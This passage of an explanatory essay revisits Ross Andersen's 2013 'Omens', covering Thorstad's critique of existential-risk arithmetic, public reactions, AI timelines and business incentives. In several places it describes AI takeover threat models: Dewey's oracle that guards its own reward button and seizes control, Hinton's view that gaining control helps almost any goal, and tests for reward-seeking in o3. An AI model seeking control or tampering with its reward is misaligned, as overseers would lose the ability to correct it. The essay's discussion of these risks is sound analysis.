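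A commenter on Centauri Dreams objected to the whole approach, arguing that we owe far more to people who exist than to people not yet conceived. An apple grower, the commenter wrote, is more upset when a storm blows down a fruit-bearing tree than when birds eat seeds that might have become trees. The commenter was happy to help both living and future people but would never sacrifice a living generation to secure later ones.

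The comparison matches how people ordinarily feel, but a grower can ignore lost seeds because there are always more. If birds were about to eat every apple seed in the world, the grower would probably worry about the seeds too. We also can't ignore people merely because they don't exist yet. Burying waste that will poison a town in 200 years is wrong, even though nobody who will live there has been born. But those people will exist, so the example doesn't show that we wrong anyone by failing to bring them into existence. Philosophers still disagree about whether an absence of future people is a loss at all. The apple grower's view is reasonable, and Bostrom's multiplication doesn't refute it.

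### Thorstad's criticism of the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to count future lives but thinks the calculations are mistaken. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he points out that Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years, which is much harder to change than the risk this century. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity would need to keep its average risk below about 2 in a million per century. Ord's estimate for this century is tens of thousands of times higher. Thorstad also doubts that future populations would be as large as the planet could support, since people may choose to have fewer children.

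His *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) uses a simple model, which Ord had also discussed in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at one in six, that comes to 5v. If we removed all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, the total would rise to 6v. The gain is one century's worth of value, whatever r is. So people who think the risk is high every century can't also claim that surviving this one secures trillions of lives, because humanity would probably go extinct within the next few centuries.

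Ord answers that the danger is temporary because humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise, and that the risk should fall if humanity gets through this period. That would greatly change the result. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a thousand in every later century, removing this century's risk is worth about 167v. Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time, and he thinks the arguments for expecting this are weak. Settling other planets, for example, would help against asteroids but not against a hostile AI that could follow us.

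Thorstad's criticism weakens the claim that any reduction in risk, however tiny, outweighs everything else we could do. It does much less to weaken the ordinary case for reducing a large risk. Suppose AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody this century. Lowering that to 9 per cent would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, not far short of the number saved by eradicating smallpox. The apple grower could accept that argument too, since it counts no future lives. But the argument holds only if the danger is that large and somebody knows how to reduce it.

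## How the essay spread, and the dispute over whether such AI was near

The danger AI poses to people alive today depends partly on how soon anyone could build a machine like Dewey's oracle. On 27 February 2013, two days after Aeon published "Omens", readers on sites that had linked to it began arguing about how soon that could happen.

### Who passed it on

Jason Kottke quoted Dewey's whole story about the oracle on his link blog, kottke.org, in a post titled *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* He called the story "the most harrowing thing I've read in months".

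The science and science-fiction site io9 also led with AI. Its article *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* said the Oxford group considered AI "a much more deadly threat" than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. That overstates what Andersen reported, since Dewey held the idea only "lightly". Andersen's essay doesn't discuss global warming.

A meteor had exploded over southern Russia in mid-February, and an asteroid had narrowly missed the Earth the same week. Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct that never occurred* opens with both events, then ranks the essay's dangers from least to most frightening: nuclear weapons, engineered microbes, AI and finally the absence of any sign of alien civilizations. Quartz also wrongly attributed Dewey's description of the machine guarding its button to Bostrom, the institute's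 director, and left out Dewey's doubts.

Other sites left AI out. Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, praised the essay but set AI aside "for today at least" to discuss the argument about Mars. He thought the number of future lives at stake was a reason to settle other worlds, partly so that somebody would survive a runaway AI. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quoted Andersen on technological risk in general and on future lives. The Future of Humanity Institute said on its website that the essay had been "very popular".

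*Well written article on the future of humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called "Omens" perhaps the best introduction to existential risk for a general audience. The forum's members had discussed dangerous AI for years, so they already knew the argument and valued the essay as a version they could show to other people.

### How near the essay put it

Andersen wrote that, so far, "time is on the human side". He said computer science could be ten "paradigm-shifting insights" away from AGI, and that each might take an Einstein. He gave no source for the number and didn't say what the ten insights would be, so nobody can count how many have arrived. His estimate also left out the progress that can come from running a known method with far more data and computing power. Since 2013, AI has advanced through both new insights and this kind of scaling.

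He offered two pieces of evidence that the field was moving. One was a "huge breakthrough" the year before by a team under Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Andersen doesn't identify it, but it was probably the program that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify what photographs showed. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built it using deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple units and adjusts the connections between them to reduce errors. They trained their network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

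Andersen asked Dewey whether Hinton's work gave him pause. Dewey called it important but said that "the really impressive stuff is hidden away inside AI journals". This was a poor guess, because deep learning became the basis of nearly all the leading AI systems of the next decade.

Dewey's own example was a program that learned to play Pac-Man. By his account, a team from the University of Alberta put it into a three-dimensional version of the game, like a corn maze, without telling it the rules, and punished it when a ghost caught it. The closest match is the program in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and colleagues. None of them listed Alberta as their institution, though Veness later worked there. Their maze was a flat grid of 17 by 17 squares, but the program couldn't see it from above, which may explain the comparison to a corn maze.

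At every move the program received 16 bits of information. Four showed which neighbouring squares were walls, and four showed whether a ghost was in plain view in each direction. Seven more gave hints about food, and the last showed whether a power pill was working. The program lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and it gained 10 for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

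AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, devised by Hutter, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper on agents that interfere with their own reward. It considers every computable hypothesis ρ about how its surroundings work and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K(ρ)), where K(ρ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses the hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out that calculation, so Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all computable hypotheses with a family of simple models that predict the next bits from recent ones, and sampled possible futures instead of working through all of them.

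For Pac-Man, the program typically ran 500 simulations before each move, looking only four moves ahead. It based its predictions on roughly the last 96 bits of its history, which covered a little under four moves at 26 bits each. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

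The same method also learned to play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, so Dewey's phrase "little sparkles of generality" was fair. But it learned each game from scratch, and it needed about half a million moves to play noughts and crosses nearly perfectly against an opponent who moved at random. It also differed greatly from the oracle, whose plans cover the entire future.

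Two years after the essay, DeepMind researchers, including Veness, combined the two lines of work. They used reward to train a deep network to play Atari games, giving it only the pixels on the screen and the score. Discover's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* reported that it reached an expert level at many of them. Dewey was right that learning from reward in unfamiliar surroundings was worth watching, but it needed Hinton's kind of network to work on raw images.

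### What readers objected

The thread *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* on the discussion site MetaFilter ran from 27 to 28 February 2013. The post on Centauri Dreams drew 51 comments, some of them in March. Most of the people in both discussions used pseudonyms and claimed no expertise in AI, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

The first comment on MetaFilter dismissed the section on AI as "a tired SF cliche masquerading as deep philosophical insight". The criticism has a point, since a familiar story can seem more likely than it is. But some ideas from science fiction have become real. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, and anyone who dismissed them in 1940 because they came from a novel would have been wrong.

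A commenter called flabdablet gave a better reason for doubt. They argued that the human brain is so compact and uses so little energy that a machine of similar ability might need "at least several orders of magnitude more power". Faster computers wouldn't necessarily solve this, they thought, because growth that looks exponential often levels off. Flabdablet, then 51, expected human-level AI to remain science fiction for the rest of their life.

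The point about power was correct. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. But such a data centre can serve a vast number of people at once, and companies have been willing to pay for the electricity, so the inefficiency made AI expensive without preventing its development. The forecast has held up less well, since AI systems now match or beat skilled people at much intellectual work.

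On Centauri Dreams, a reader called Astronist objected that the idea of an AI designing a better AI assumes a being of intelligence X can deliberately engineer one of intelligence X+1, and that "this has not yet been demonstrated". Astronist added that nobody understood intelligence very well.

Another reader replied that people can build something without understanding it. If people could understand the design of a mind only when its IQ was at least 25 points below their own, nobody could deliberately design a mind as good as the best human ones. But programmers could still make some reasonable guesses, have a computer try huge numbers of variants and keep whichever did best. Evolution produced human brains in this way, with no understanding involved, and a computer can run trials much faster. A further comment argued that a program which improves itself only has to recognise a smarter version,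 much as people can tell that somebody else is cleverer than they are.

The reply was largely right. Deep learning usually adjusts one network in many small steps rather than breeding generations of rivals, but it also finds solutions that no programmer wrote and nobody fully understands. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned to play far better than the people who built it. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, describes its victory over a world champion as one of the most influential demonstrations of deep learning. More recent systems have proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Astronist's objection now applies only to a superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

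This kind of search needs a way to score the results, however. A computer can determine who won a game of Go or check a proof, but judgement about politics or medicine is much harder to score, especially when the machine's answers draw on knowledge the judge lacks. This gives some reason to expect slower progress in those fields. The need for a score also brings back the problem with Dewey's button, because a search finds whatever scores well, whether or not people wanted it.

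Other readers thought other problems should come before AI. On MetaFilter, Artw ranked it well below pollution and resource depletion. Authorized User complained that the essay skipped all the stages before a superintelligent oracle. In this commenter's view, people would first build programs that could model the world but not make plans, then general intelligences less clever than humans, and would learn a lot about minds along the way. The commenter thought it would be better to deal with "more concrete threats" in the meantime.

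Authorized User was right that developers would build weaker general systems first, and researchers have been able to run experiments on them, including the tests for reward-seeking on OpenAI's o3. But the stages came quickly, and companies now deliberately build systems that make plans and carry them out. The main reason to put off dealing with AI was that it was hypothetical, and it no longer is. Artw's ranking could still be right, since progress in AI doesn't make pollution less harmful, and society can work on both.

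A MetaFilter user called "This, of course, alludes to you" thought everyone had missed the real horror, which was that employers who now have to hire clever people and put up with their qualms could one day buy as many obedient minds as they liked. Another user, flabdablet, asked why an AI cleverer than any of us wouldn't have qualms of its own. It might, but employers would have a reason to prefer an AI without them. Andersen's essay doesn't consider this danger, which could arise even if AI never turned on its owners.

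### Would anyone pay for it?

Artw also linked to an argument from the month before, when *Omens* hadn't come out yet. The novelist Bruce Sterling and io9 disagreed about whether anyone would want to build such a machine. The essay takes for granted that somebody would.

Sterling was answering the annual question from the website Edge (2013), which asked a group of thinkers what people should worry about. He said they could stop worrying about the Singularity, the writer Vernor Vinge's name for the moment when superhuman intelligence ends the human era. Computers were no closer to being "self-aware" than in the 1960s, he wrote, and "a Singularity has no business model". He argued that no powerful group wanted one. Google had just hired Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known champion, but Sterling thought a commercial company wouldn't fund the end of the world. Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish,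 repeated the argument in *Have No Fear Of Killer Robots*.

Dvorsky (2013), in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, replied that nobody has to want a Singularity, because the steps towards one are profitable. He cited an AI researcher's estimate that moving from keyword search to machines that answer questions could earn about a trillion dollars. Armed forces would also fund the work to keep rivals from getting ahead, and some scientists would continue it out of curiosity. He added that the machines only had to become too complex for people to understand and control, and did not need to be self-aware.

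Dvorsky was clearly right about motives. According to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*, by February 2026 OpenAI was reporting 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, a machine that answers questions. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, largely for AI, and several say they are trying to build superintelligence. Businesses have also found uses for the results. A 2026 essay in the London Review of Books reports that in computer programming "the technology works, and the jobs are disappearing".

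Parts of Sterling's case still hold. Heavy spending shows only that investors expect a profit, and a collapse in investment could slow progress. He was also right that a company has no interest in killing its customers, but that is a weak safeguard, because Dewey's oracle looks like an excellent product until it takes over. Dvorsky was wrong about the form the technology would take. He expected "highly specialized" systems descended from stock-trading programs and from Watson, the IBM machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the money went to general-purpose language models.

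Andersen, too, misjudged how people would behave. He thought few would build a "genie", an AI that could act on the world to grant wishes. He imagined instead an oracle in an Alaskan mountain vault, surrounded by explosives and able to answer only "yes" or "no". OpenAI put ChatGPT on the open internet in late 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Companies soon gave such systems tools for browsing the web, running programs and acting on a user's behalf. The essay was too optimistic in imagining that an AI's owners would at least try to keep it locked up.

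### Later accounts

Later in 2013, the documentary maker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, a book warning general readers about AI, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. The first part of The New Yorker's November 2015 profile of Bostrom is headed "Omens", which may be a coincidence, since the word would suit any article about his work.

By then, experts were objecting, much as readers had in 2013, that the danger was science fiction or far off. In *The Doomsday Invention*, the profile's print title, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. AI systems at the time could "barely guide robots to open doors". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared the worry to fear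 of overpopulation on Mars. Knowing the field did not make these researchers good judges of how fast it would move.

Hinton himself later became worried. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, and that nobody knows how to keep an AI from adopting it. Dewey gave a similar reason for thinking that most motivations would be dangerous if strongly pursued. Hinton's authority makes the argument hard to dismiss as the work of people who don't understand the technology, though it doesn't prove the argument.

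*Omens* remained a common starting point for readers new to Bostrom. *Nick Bostrom an introduction*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the Aeon and New Yorker profiles for Bostrom's biography. Andersen went on to write about AI for The Atlantic. In 2023 he argued there against giving AI control of nuclear weapons and wrote *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a long report on OpenAI. His interviewees for the report included the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had helped Hinton build the winning ImageNet network in 2012.
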